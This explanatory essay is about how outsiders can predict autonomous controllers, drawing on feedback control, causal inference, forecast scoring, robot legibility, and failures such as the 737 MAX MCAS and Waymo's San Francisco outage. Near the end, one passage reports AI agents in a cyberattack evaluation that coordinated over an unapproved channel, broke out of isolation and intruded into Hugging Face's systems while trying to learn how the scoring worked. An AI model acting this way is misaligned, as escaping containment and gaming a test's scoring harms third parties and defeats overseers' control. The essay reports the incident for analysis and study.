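# Predicting an Autonomous Controller from Outside, and Why It Takes Causal Knowledge

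## What is an autonomous controller, and what can an outsider see of it?

An autonomous controller is a device or program that senses part of its surroundings and acts on them to bring about or maintain some condition, without a person choosing each act. Examples include a room thermostat, a car's cruise control, the driving software of a robotaxi, and an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a computer. People affected by a controller's acts often have to guess what it will do. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb relies on a guess about one car, and a regulator who licenses a fleet relies on a guess about how all its cars will behave. Control engineers, statisticians and AI safety researchers have each studied part of the question of how good such guesses can be, and whether they require knowledge of cause and effect or only a long record of past behaviour.

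*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) uses "control system" to mean something that draws on a source of energy to hold a measurable property of its environment at or near a set value while other influences push the property away from that value. A nail that keeps a picture in place is not a controller in this sense, because it draws on no source of energy.

### One turn of the loop

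The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* uses the example of a house with its thermostat set to 65°F on a day when it is 50°F outside. Engineers call the target value, here 65°F, the setpoint. A sensor in the thermostat measures the temperature of the air around it. When the reading drops slightly below the setpoint, the thermostat's action is to open the gas valve, and the furnace lights. Heat then enters the house faster than it leaks out, and the air warms until the reading is slightly above the setpoint. The thermostat then shuts the furnace off, the house cools, and the cycle repeats. The house is the plant, meaning the part of the world the controller acts on (the chapter also counts the furnace as part of the plant). Everything else that changes the temperature is a disturbance, such as heat lost through the walls and roof, wind, or an open door.

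The thermostat's action changes what it senses next. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. The loop is open if something breaks the cycle, as when a boiler runs on a timer regardless of the indoor temperature. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a textbook on feedback, explains that each system in a closed loop influences the other, so their behaviour over time is strongly coupled. To forecast when the furnace will run, an outsider therefore needs to know something about the house as well as the thermostat, because the same thermostat will cycle more often in a draughty house than in a well-insulated one.

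Cruise control shows what closing the loop buys. In the chapter's simplified car, one more degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill gradient takes off 5, so the speed is y = 10u − 5w, where u is the throttle angle in degrees and w the gradient in per cent. A controller that ignores the speedometer sets the throttle once, at 6.5 degrees for a target of 65 mph, and the car slows to 60 on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed: u = 10(r − y), with r the target. Putting this into the first equation and solving for y gives

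y = (100r − 5w) / 101

and the same hill now costs 5/101 of a mile per hour, about 0.05. (On the flat the car settles at about 64.4 mph instead of 65, because this simple rule needs some shortfall to open the throttle at all.) The throttle absorbs the hill by opening about half a degree further. Someone who watches only the speed sees almost nothing of the hill or of the controller's response to it, which is one reason why records of controllers make poor evidence about causes.

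Full driving software runs many such loops together. Its sensors detect lanes, signals and other road users. The target is a route, a position in the lane and a safe gap to the car ahead, and the actions are steering, braking and throttle. The plant is the car on its road, and the disturbances include gusts of wind and swerving cyclists. Other people are also part of the loop. When the car edges into a junction, other drivers react, and its sensors detect their reactions a moment later.

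In a language-model agent, the loop consists mostly of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's Codex CLI, a program that writes and changes code on a user's own machine. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the working folder, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again, repeating until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. The tool's output is the sensor reading, the tool call is the action, and the computer with its files is the plant. If a colleague edits the same file while the agent is working, that edit is a disturbance. The target is a sentence rather than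 a number, so it is less precise than a thermostat's, and two people may disagree over whether the agent has reached it.

### Learned rules and memory

A thermostat might turn the furnace on below 64 degrees and off above 66. A person wrote that rule, and anyone who reads it can work out what the device will do at any temperature. A training procedure, rather than a person, produced much of the rule inside a language model, by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the resulting behaviour scored well on examples or trials. Even the designers of such a system can be in an outsider's position. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from the AI company DeepMind (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), points out that the designers know the system's architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but that the interplay of the three still produces behaviour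 that is "generally intractable to predict".

Learning can change the target as well. Some thermostats use a motion detector to learn when people are home and work out the desired temperature from the pattern, so the setpoint at four in the afternoon may be one that nobody typed in. Kennaway notes that an industrial controller's target may be set by an operator on a dial, while a living organism's target is somewhere inside it and may be hard to discover. Controllers with learned targets are more like the organism in this respect.

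Memory complicates the outsider's position further, and even the plain thermostat has a little. At a reading of exactly 65 the furnace is on if the house is warming up and off if it is cooling down, so the reading alone does not settle the action. Déletang and colleagues write the general case as two equations for the agent,

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t) and a_t = A(m_t)

where o_t is what the agent observes at step t, m_t is the state of its memory and a_t is its action. Two more equations describe the world: its state follows from its previous state and the agent's last action, and the observation follows from its state. All four functions also take a random number as an input, and whoever fixes that number can replay a run exactly. An outsider who sees o_t but not the memory may see one input lead to two different actions and put the difference down to chance.

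In Codex, the memory is the conversation itself, since every earlier message and tool result goes back into the prompt. Much of it is readable, but the model's reasoning comes back to the user's machine as a summary plus an encrypted portion, and when the conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, as Bolin explains. From then on, the computer's owner can no longer read everything the next action depends on.

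### Three levels of access

An outsider is anyone other than the controller itself who must predict its behaviour, such as an operator, an auditor, a regulator, a bystander, or the designer. Outsiders differ in how much access they have to the controller. Some can only watch it. Some can also run experiments, choosing an input and seeing how the controller responds. Others can do both and also read the design or internals, such as a wiring diagram, source code, or the numbers that training produced.

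On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. Someone watching could not tell whether a car had broken down or was waiting for something. Waymo could look inside the system, and it explained the cause within days in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests a confirmation check before crossing. The outage triggered so many requests at once that they backed up and some responses came late.

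Someone who can run experiments is much better placed than an onlooker, who must wait for interesting cases to turn up, but there are too many possible cases to test them all. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) observes that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs to a large model, so the results depend on which techniques the tester uses. Reading the controller's internals can avoid this problem if a person wrote its rule. If the rule was learned, the reader may know every number in it and still not know what behavior those numbers will produce together.

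The literature uses the same terms for different degrees of access, so a reader cannot tell from "black-box" alone whether an outsider can experiment or only observe. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* uses "Black Box" for a system that is not wholly open to direct observation. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, "black-box access" includes the right to query the model, so it covers experiments, and grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write about investigations after an accident and use "grey-box access" to mean access to the logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but not to the model's internals.

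Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an incident in which three parties investigate the same AI assistant with different access to it. A financial firm deploys the assistant, which starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. The firm has the logs and can replay events against the components it controls. The company that made the model can test whether someone poisoned its training data. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so it has to reason from a surrogate, a substitute model built to imitate the original, and its conclusion deserves less confidence. They add that access in practice is more uneven than any classification suggests. An investigator may have the model's weights (the learned numbers) without the training data, or logs without the instructions that were in force.

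Outsiders usually cannot choose their level of access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties who assess the most advanced AI systems can often only send queries and read the answers, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

### What makes an input novel

Every forecast is based on some record, whether a log of a million miles or a neighbour's memory of last winter. A novel input is an input or condition that the record does not cover. It can be novel in three ways, and each requires different knowledge.

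The simplest case is an extreme value, a familiar quantity outside its usual range. A furnace has to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year. If a day is colder than the installer allowed for, the furnace runs continuously and the house still cools. A neighbour who had learned over ten winters that the room stays near 65 would be wrong that day, although the thermostat's rule has not changed.

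A new combination puts familiar values together in an unfamiliar way. Déletang and colleagues trained a software agent in T-shaped mazes with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. A maze with a sand floor and the pill on the right would be a new combination, even though the agent has met both features before. The agent's perfect record up to that point would be consistent with a program that heads for the pill or with one that turns left on sand and right on grass. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make 1,048,576 combinations, so any record of ordinary size lacks most combinations of ordinary circumstances.

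A mechanism has changed when one thing no longer determines another the way it used to. Suppose the thermostat's sensor sticks at 60. With the setpoint at 65, the furnace will never shut off, however hot the room gets, because the reading no longer depends on the room. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a milder case, in which one of its writers had new ovens installed against the other side of the wall where the thermostat hung. His study now gets very cold whenever dinner is baking on a cold day. The thermostat works as before, but its reading now also depends on heat from the ovens.

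A suspended road rule belongs here too. During the San Francisco outage, traffic signals no longer determined who went first, so drivers had to work it out among themselves or obey a police officer. The number of confirmation requests that evening was also extreme. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company reports that its confirmation procedure had been effective during smaller outages, but a forecaster who relied on those outages would have known the rule for a single junction and still misjudged the effect across the city.

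### Correlation and cause

A barometer's needle falls when air pressure drops. Anyone who keeps a diary of the needle and the weather will find that a low needle and rain go together. This is a correlation, a regularity in recorded data that makes one quantity useful for guessing another. Low pressure moves the needle and also goes with the rising, cooling air from which rain falls, but the needle does not cause the rain. A factor that influences two quantities in this way, so that they are correlated though neither causes the other, is a confounder.

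Pressing the needle down with a finger doesn't change the weather. This is an intervention, which means setting a quantity from outside instead of observing the value it takes. Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of y when one observes x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x.

Suppose the diary covers 100 days. Pressure was low on 30 of them, and it rained on 24 of those. Pressure was high on the other 70, and it rained on 7 of those. The needle matched the pressure every day, so P(rain | needle low) is 24/30, or 0.8. If someone pushes the needle to low with a finger, regardless of the pressure, the chance of rain stays at its overall rate, so P(rain | do(needle low)) is 31/100, or 0.31. The diary's needle and rain columns alone are not enough to work out which figure applies when someone pushes the needle. The same two columns could also have come from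 a world in which needles caused rain, where the chance of rain after pushing the needle to low would be 0.8.

A causal model describes which quantities determine which others, and how, so we can use it to work out what follows from an intervention. The model for the barometer has three lines: the weather determines the pressure, the pressure determines the needle's position, and the pressure and chance determine whether it rains. To represent the finger moving the needle, we replace the needle's line with "low". The line for rain does not include the needle, so nothing about rain changes. Déletang and colleagues use models of this form for software agents, with an equation for each quantity.

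The diary is still a good guide to whether to take an umbrella, as long as the needle moves freely and nobody touches it.

The maze has the same causal structure as the barometer example. The designer of the training mazes correlated the floor with the pill's position, and this choice is the confounder. Someone who watches the agent in enough of those mazes can estimate P(turns left | pill on the left) precisely. P(turns left | do(pill on the left)) is a different quantity, and the direct way to measure it is to move the pill without changing the floor.

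## What does it mean to predict a controller's behaviour?

A claim that a controller is predictable is incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting, from what information, what they are predicting, how far ahead, and how precisely. In a house with the thermostat set to 65°F, nobody can say whether the furnace will be burning at 3:10 next Tuesday, because that depends on the weather and on who leaves a door open. But anyone living there can say that the room will probably be between 63 and 67 degrees at that time, and someone with last year's gas bills can make a fair guess at the house's gas consumption for the month.

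A prediction can be about a single action (the car will brake now), a whole course of action (every turn and lane change on the way to the airport), an outcome (the passenger will arrive unhurt) or the conditions in which the controller will fail (fog on mountain roads). A cyclist alongside the car may need to predict half a second ahead, while a city that licenses a fleet may need to predict several years ahead. Predicting further ahead isn't always harder. The gas used in a whole January is easier to predict than the gas used in one afternoon hour, because mild and cold spells partly cancel out. The forecaster may be a person, a separate program, or the controller itself if it reports how confident it is. Forecasters also differ in what they know, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can predict more than one who knows only that the company's cars usually arrive.

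### Predicting success instead of actions

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), argue that outsiders should usually try to predict whether an AI system will succeed, rather than the steps it will take. They call success "validity", which can mean a correct answer, a safe arrival or anything else that people can measure afterwards. The base system does the task, and a second system, the "alt" system or assessor, takes a description of the task and estimates the probability that the base system will succeed. For example, a driverless car's software turns a journey into steering and braking, while its assessor turns the same journey into a probability of safe arrival, such as 0.9, without modelling the steering. The car's exact path depends on other road users, whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail, but most variations in that behaviour don't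 affect whether the car arrives safely.

A forecaster can know exactly what a system will do and still not know whether it will succeed. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that routes customers' complaints to five departments. Suppose it sends every complaint to the fourth department, where 15% of them belong. Its actions are easy to predict. But to predict which complaints it will route correctly, a forecaster has to work out which ones belong in the fourth department, and that is part of the problem the router was supposed to solve.

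Their formal definition of unpredictability is

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the task, s the system and u the user. V is the system's success and v is what actually happened. A forecaster p̂ is a rule that assigns probabilities to success, F is the set of forecasters that a given budget allows, S is the penalty for a bad forecast, and E is the average over the situations in which people use the system. Unpredictability is the average penalty of the best forecaster in F, so a controller can be predictable for one set of forecasters and unpredictable for another.

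The definition does not require a forecaster to model causes, and any rule with a small enough penalty qualifies. But the average covers only a stated mix of situations, so a low Q does not guarantee accurate predictions for inputs from outside that mix.

### Scoring a forecaster

Counting wrong guesses, the obvious way to penalise a forecaster, can mislead. Zhou and colleagues give a router that picks a department at random a predictability of 0.20, which does not fit their description of predictability as the best forecaster's chance of being right. A forecaster who always predicts that this router will pick the wrong department is right for four in five complaints, without having learned anything about any of them.

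The Brier score, which they also use, is more informative. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all the forecasts, so lower is better. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

Suppose a car attempts eight journeys and completes the five on gentle roads but not the three on winding ones. A good forecaster gives each gentle journey a 0.9 probability of success and each winding one 0.2, and scores (5 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²)/8, or about 0.02. Another forecaster knows only the car's average, predicts 0.625 every time, and scores about 0.23. A third is certain the car will always arrive and scores 3/8, or 0.375, despite being right about five of the eight journeys.

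Some of the penalty may be impossible to remove. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even the best forecast, 0.7, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Statisticians call this irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty and the part that comes from missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

People do not always do well on this measure. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants forecast whether an AI system would answer questions correctly. Their average score was about 0.25, which anyone can get by saying "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. Participants distrusted the system after one mistake on a question that seemed easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question.

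### Six cars with the same average

The paper's main illustration is a set of six imaginary driving systems, A to F. Each has an expected validity of 62.5% over journeys that differ in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. A forecaster can predict well where A succeeds from the bends alone, and where B succeeds from the fog alone. For C and D, the forecaster needs both. E and F show no simple pattern in these two features, and perhaps no pattern at all.

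Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there are four grades of bend and four grades of fog, which make sixteen equally common combinations. Whatever the fog, car A completes every journey on the two gentlest grades of road, half the journeys on the third grade and none on the fourth. Car B does the same with fog in place of bends. Car C arrives whenever its bend grade and fog grade add up to five or less, which is true of ten combinations out of sixteen. Car E completes 62.5% of its journeys in every combination. The best Brier score a forecaster can expect then depends on what the forecaster knows:

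| Car | Only the average | The bends | The bends and the fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0 |
| E | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A passenger can decide whether to take car A by looking at a map. The passenger also needs a weather forecast for car C, and neither helps with car E. Car E might still be predictable to someone with different information. If it failed only when the sun was low and straight ahead, that person could predict its failures from the time and the direction of travel.

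*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, asked which of the cars was "the most predictable and hence better". That inference works only because the cars' averages are equal, since a car that never arrives is also perfectly predictable. In a competition for software agents on navigation tasks, an entry called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru could be preferable. The right choice depends on how bad an unforeseen failure is compared with turning a task down.

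A good forecaster can also raise performance by rejecting tasks that the system is likely to fail. Zhou and colleagues report an experiment in which an assessor screened tasks for four versions of the language model GPT-3, which had to reformat messy data. The assessor rejected any task with an estimated chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures but also lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on the accepted ones.

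A system's validity envelope is the range of conditions in which it is predictably good. Formally, it is the largest part of the mix of situations in which expected validity is at least ω and the forecaster's penalty is at most σ. Both thresholds apply to averages, which is a weakness. With ω = 0.9 and σ = 0.05, car A's envelope includes two combinations from the third grade of road, where half of all journeys fail, because the eight perfect combinations raise the average. A passenger concerned with a particular journey would want the thresholds to hold in each combination separately.

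### Naming an action or ruling actions out

A point prediction specifies the one thing the controller will do, such as "the car will stop 19 metres from here". A set prediction specifies a range that the controller's behaviour will stay within, such as "the car will stop within 25 metres".

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing at 30 mph. It always starts to brake within half a second of someone stepping out, and it always slows by at least 5 metres per second every second. It covers at most 6.7 metres before it brakes and 18 metres while braking, so it stops within about 25 metres. A pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead can predict that the car will stop before reaching them without knowing whether it will stop after 15 metres or 24.

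A set prediction is enough for safety if every action in the set is harmless. It can be more useful than a point prediction that is right 99 times out of 100, if nothing limits what the controller does the other time. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent that writes code can't predict the code, but can be confident that the agent won't change files outside one folder if the operating system blocks such changes.

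It is hard to find a set that is narrow enough to be useful and still certain to hold. "The car will stay in the city" is a safe prediction but doesn't help a pedestrian. The claim about 25 metres is useful, but it fails if the road is icy or the sensors miss the pedestrian, so its operating conditions must be specified. No general method can prove or disprove such claims for every possible program, but designers can choose programs for which this is possible.

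### Reliability, determinism, explanation and legibility

Reliability is how seldom a system fails. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), which defines terms raised by a panel of experts, separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable. In an extreme case, a router that always picks the wrong department fails every time, and every failure is predictable. A car that completes 99.9% of its journeys and fails on the rest without any pattern is a harder case. A forecaster who gives every journey a 0.999 chance of success has an expected Brier score of about 0.001, which is close to perfect, but never foresees a failure. By the measure of Zhou and colleagues, a very reliable system is always predictable. Someone who wants warning of failures also needs to know what share of them the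 forecaster flagged in advance.

A machine is deterministic if its present state and its inputs fix everything it does next. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) shows that such a machine can still be impossible for some forecasters to predict. Suppose a forecaster must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, and the machine reads the slip and then prints the other digit. Whichever digit the forecaster writes will be wrong, and more knowledge or computing power wouldn't help. An observer whose own forecast never reaches the machine can predict the output by reading the slip and naming the other digit. Rummens and Cuypers attribute the forecaster's failure to the prediction itself being a physical event that affects the outcome.

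Navigation software that reads published traffic forecasts creates a milder version of this problem. Suppose that when the forecast is P cars on a bridge, 1,000 − P/2 cars use it. A forecast of 1,000 brings only 500 cars, but a forecast of 667 brings about 667, so it comes true. Rummens and Cuypers expect such self-consistent forecasts to be the exception. That seems too pessimistic for quantities like traffic, because at least one self-consistent forecast always exists if the response changes smoothly with the forecast and stays within fixed limits.

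Randomness doesn't always prevent prediction. If a car picks at random between two equally safe lanes, we can still predict that it will arrive safely, even though we can't tell which lane it will take.

Explaining an event afterwards, even correctly, is different from predicting it. Zhou and colleagues consider a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel and argue that the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. Waymo could explain within days why its cars had stopped during the San Francisco power cut, but the drivers stuck behind them had needed to know beforehand. An explanation helps with the next prediction if it identifies a mechanism that will still operate. Anyone who now knows that requests for confirmation can pile up will expect delays when many traffic signals fail at once. An explanation that is only plausible is not enough, and Zhou and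 colleagues warn that language models can imitate the explanations people give.

Robotics researchers also distinguish predictability from legibility, following *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). A motion is predictable if people who know the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if people who don't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion. The two can conflict, for example when a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. People who know which cup the arm will take expect a straight reach, but for most of the way a straight reach could be heading for either cup. If the arm swings wide at the start, people can infer its goal early, but they would not have expected that path.

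*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for legibility:

Legibility = ∫ P(g* | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal g* after watching until time t, and the weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments. Suppose four moments have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. If an observer watching the straight reach assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to the right cup, the reach's legibility is 0.56. If the probabilities for the curved reach are 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, its legibility is 0.84.

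Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the robot's path could stray from the expected one. Novice users identified the goal better when the path stayed within this limit, but when it went further they found the motion confusing and became less confident about the robot's intent. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes measuring both legibility and predictability, and defines predictability as the average log-probability that someone who knows the goal would assign to each step. Pedestrians usually don't know a car's goal, so a car that slows early and visibly may serve them better than one that stops as efficiently as possible.

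### Physics, design and apparent goals

Forecasters also differ in how they predict. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, the forecaster finds out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The strategy should work for anything in principle, but for a computer or a whole car it requires far more detail than anyone can gather.

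In the design stance, the forecaster assumes that a system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The assumption fails when the system is broken or is in conditions that its designer didn't plan for. Dennett's example is an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, whose behaviour the forecaster has to predict from physics instead.

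In the intentional stance, the forecaster treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. A chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program can still expect it not to take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett applies this strategy even to a thermostat, and he holds that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail really has beliefs, but a forecaster can use the strategy without accepting that conclusion.

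Predictions from goals can succeed even if the path to the goal is unknown. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett compares an Earthling, who predicts from beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts every physical path. The Earthling's prediction comes true because patterns of belief and desire hold despite physical variations. In a controller, feedback corrects for such variations. Cruise control holds a car near 65 mph over many different hills, so a forecaster who knows the target speed can predict the car's speed without a map.

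The intentional stance fails if the thing is not rational enough, or if the forecaster is wrong about its goal or its information. If a thermostat's sensor is stuck, a forecaster who assumes that the thermostat "knows" the room's temperature will predict its behaviour wrongly. To correct the forecast, the forecaster has to learn about the sensor, which means returning to the device's design and physical state.

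The design stance works less well for controllers with learned rules, because nobody specified what the controller should do for each input. Forecasters then tend to rely on apparent goals, but more than one goal may fit the recorded behaviour. The maze agent, for example, might have been heading for the pill or only matching its turns to the floor.

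## Why does safe operation depend on prediction, and what do the rules demand?

To make a machine safe, engineers start by listing the ways it could hurt someone. They then add a guard against each one, such as a fence around an industrial robot or a second sensor in case the first fails. A hazard nobody listed gets no guard, except by luck. The list is a forecast, and the later steps in keeping people safe around a controller need other kinds of forecasts.

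### From naming hazards to assigning blame

A list of hazards should cover everything harmful the controller might do in its operating conditions, but it needs only a rough idea of how bad and how likely each item is. *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* (Smith, 2022) describes how regulators in fields such as nuclear energy would ideally demand certainty under all conditions, but had to set a threshold of acceptable risk instead as software grew more complex. Developers now try to meet the threshold by testing parts separately, keeping the system in a well-known environment, and looking for every failure mode and hazardous state. They often present the results as a safety case, which is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the system has reached the threshold.

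Smith's example is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's blood. Between 2005 and 2009, the United States recorded 56,000 incidents with these pumps, including injuries and deaths, and the regulator responded by suggesting software validation and safety cases. Newer pumps are starting to assess autonomously whether a requested dose is dangerous. If a pump learns this from past doses, its data may not cover a patient connected to several pumps at once, so the people listing hazards have to anticipate that case.

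Setting limits on use requires a forecast that connects failures to conditions. Suppose a delivery drone makes 11,000 flights and crashes 11 times. The average of one crash per 1,000 flights doesn't help the operator decide when to ground it. But if 10 of the crashes happened on the 1,000 flights in strong wind, the operator can avoid most crashes by grounding the drone in strong wind, which cancels only one flight in eleven. Zhou and colleagues argue that, for AI systems in general, a rule for refusing tasks works only if someone can confidently estimate when the probability of harm is too high.

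If a person is supposed to take over, the forecast must come early enough for them to do so. A car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres every second. A driver who needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel must therefore get the warning at least 230 metres before the trouble, such as fog in which the car will fail. The designer also has to forecast what the person will do with the warning, which is easy to overlook.

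Bystanders haven't read the safety case and must predict what the car will do a few seconds ahead from what they can see. A cyclist needs to know that the car behind will not pass too closely, and a firefighter needs to know whether a car will stay put while a hose lies across the road. A set prediction is usually enough for them. Some bystanders can be taught, and Waymo reported in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars.

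Zhou and colleagues describe liability for damage caused by AI as applying when a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. A harm is foreseeable if any available and diligent method could have predicted it, so a developer who never tried to predict it can still be liable. The prediction can be coarse, since a court doesn't ask whether the developer could have named the victim. But the claim that a different decision would have avoided the harm is about an intervention, as in the barometer example, and a record of what happened doesn't establish it alone.

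### Three forecasts that failed

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls.) Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report on Boeing by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps up whenever the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

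Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Because of this prediction, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, but it did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have shaken the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

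Two planes crashed after MCAS received false sensor readings. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the difference reached 59 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes on the Lion Air flight, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. The two crashes killed 346 people.

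MCAS followed its rule throughout, so anyone who knew the rule and the sensor reading could have predicted its next push almost to the second. The prediction that failed was about how the sensor, program and pilots would behave together. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same 20-degree sensor error. They noticed the repeated movements, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used and completed the flight by hand. The controller and its input were alike on both flights, so the outcome depended on the crew. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that the crews in the accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

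Waymo predicted that a single car at a dark traffic signal would treat it as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation. On 20 December 2025, a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Mijares Torres. The requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars waited in the road.

This can happen suddenly. As a made-up example, suppose Waymo can answer 10 requests a minute. A small outage produces 8 a minute, and every car gets an answer promptly. An outage twice the size produces 16 a minute, so the queue grows by 6 every minute. After half an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 18 minutes. Records from any number of small outages would show no delay. To foresee it, a forecaster has to know that the cars share one queue and that Waymo can answer only a limited number of requests a minute.

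Stopped robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed to pictures of this and suggested that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It explained that the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment, and it is now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they cross with less hesitation. This account comes from Waymo itself, which reported how many signals its cars crossed but not how many cars got stuck.

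The third forecast was that AI agents would stay inside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to isolate each one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

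Here the input was the task itself, which OpenAI had chosen. An outsider could have guessed from the agents' apparent goal of scoring well that they would take an interest in the scoring program, but it would have been much harder to guess that this would lead them to another company's computers. OpenAI did not need to guess this as long as the isolation worked, because the isolation was meant to guarantee a set prediction about where the agents could act. When the isolation failed, so did the set prediction, and there was no good point prediction to use instead.

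### What the rules ask for

The demand for predictability is most explicit in the law of armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for predictability, human supervision and limits on operation. In *Autonomous weapons*, its May 2021 recommendations, the ICRC called on all states to expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons.

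The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone has activated it. The weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where. But the law, as the ICRC reads it, requires a person to judge whether each attack is lawful, and the last chance to do so is at activation. The ICRC therefore concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across its whole area of operation and for as long as it is active.

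This requires a set prediction. A commander doesn't need to know which warship the weapon will hit, provided that everything it could hit is a lawful target. The ICRC argues that nobody can make this assessment unless strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small. It also wants to restrict targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time. The bus may be a lawful target when the weapon is activated but a protected civilian object by the time of the strike.

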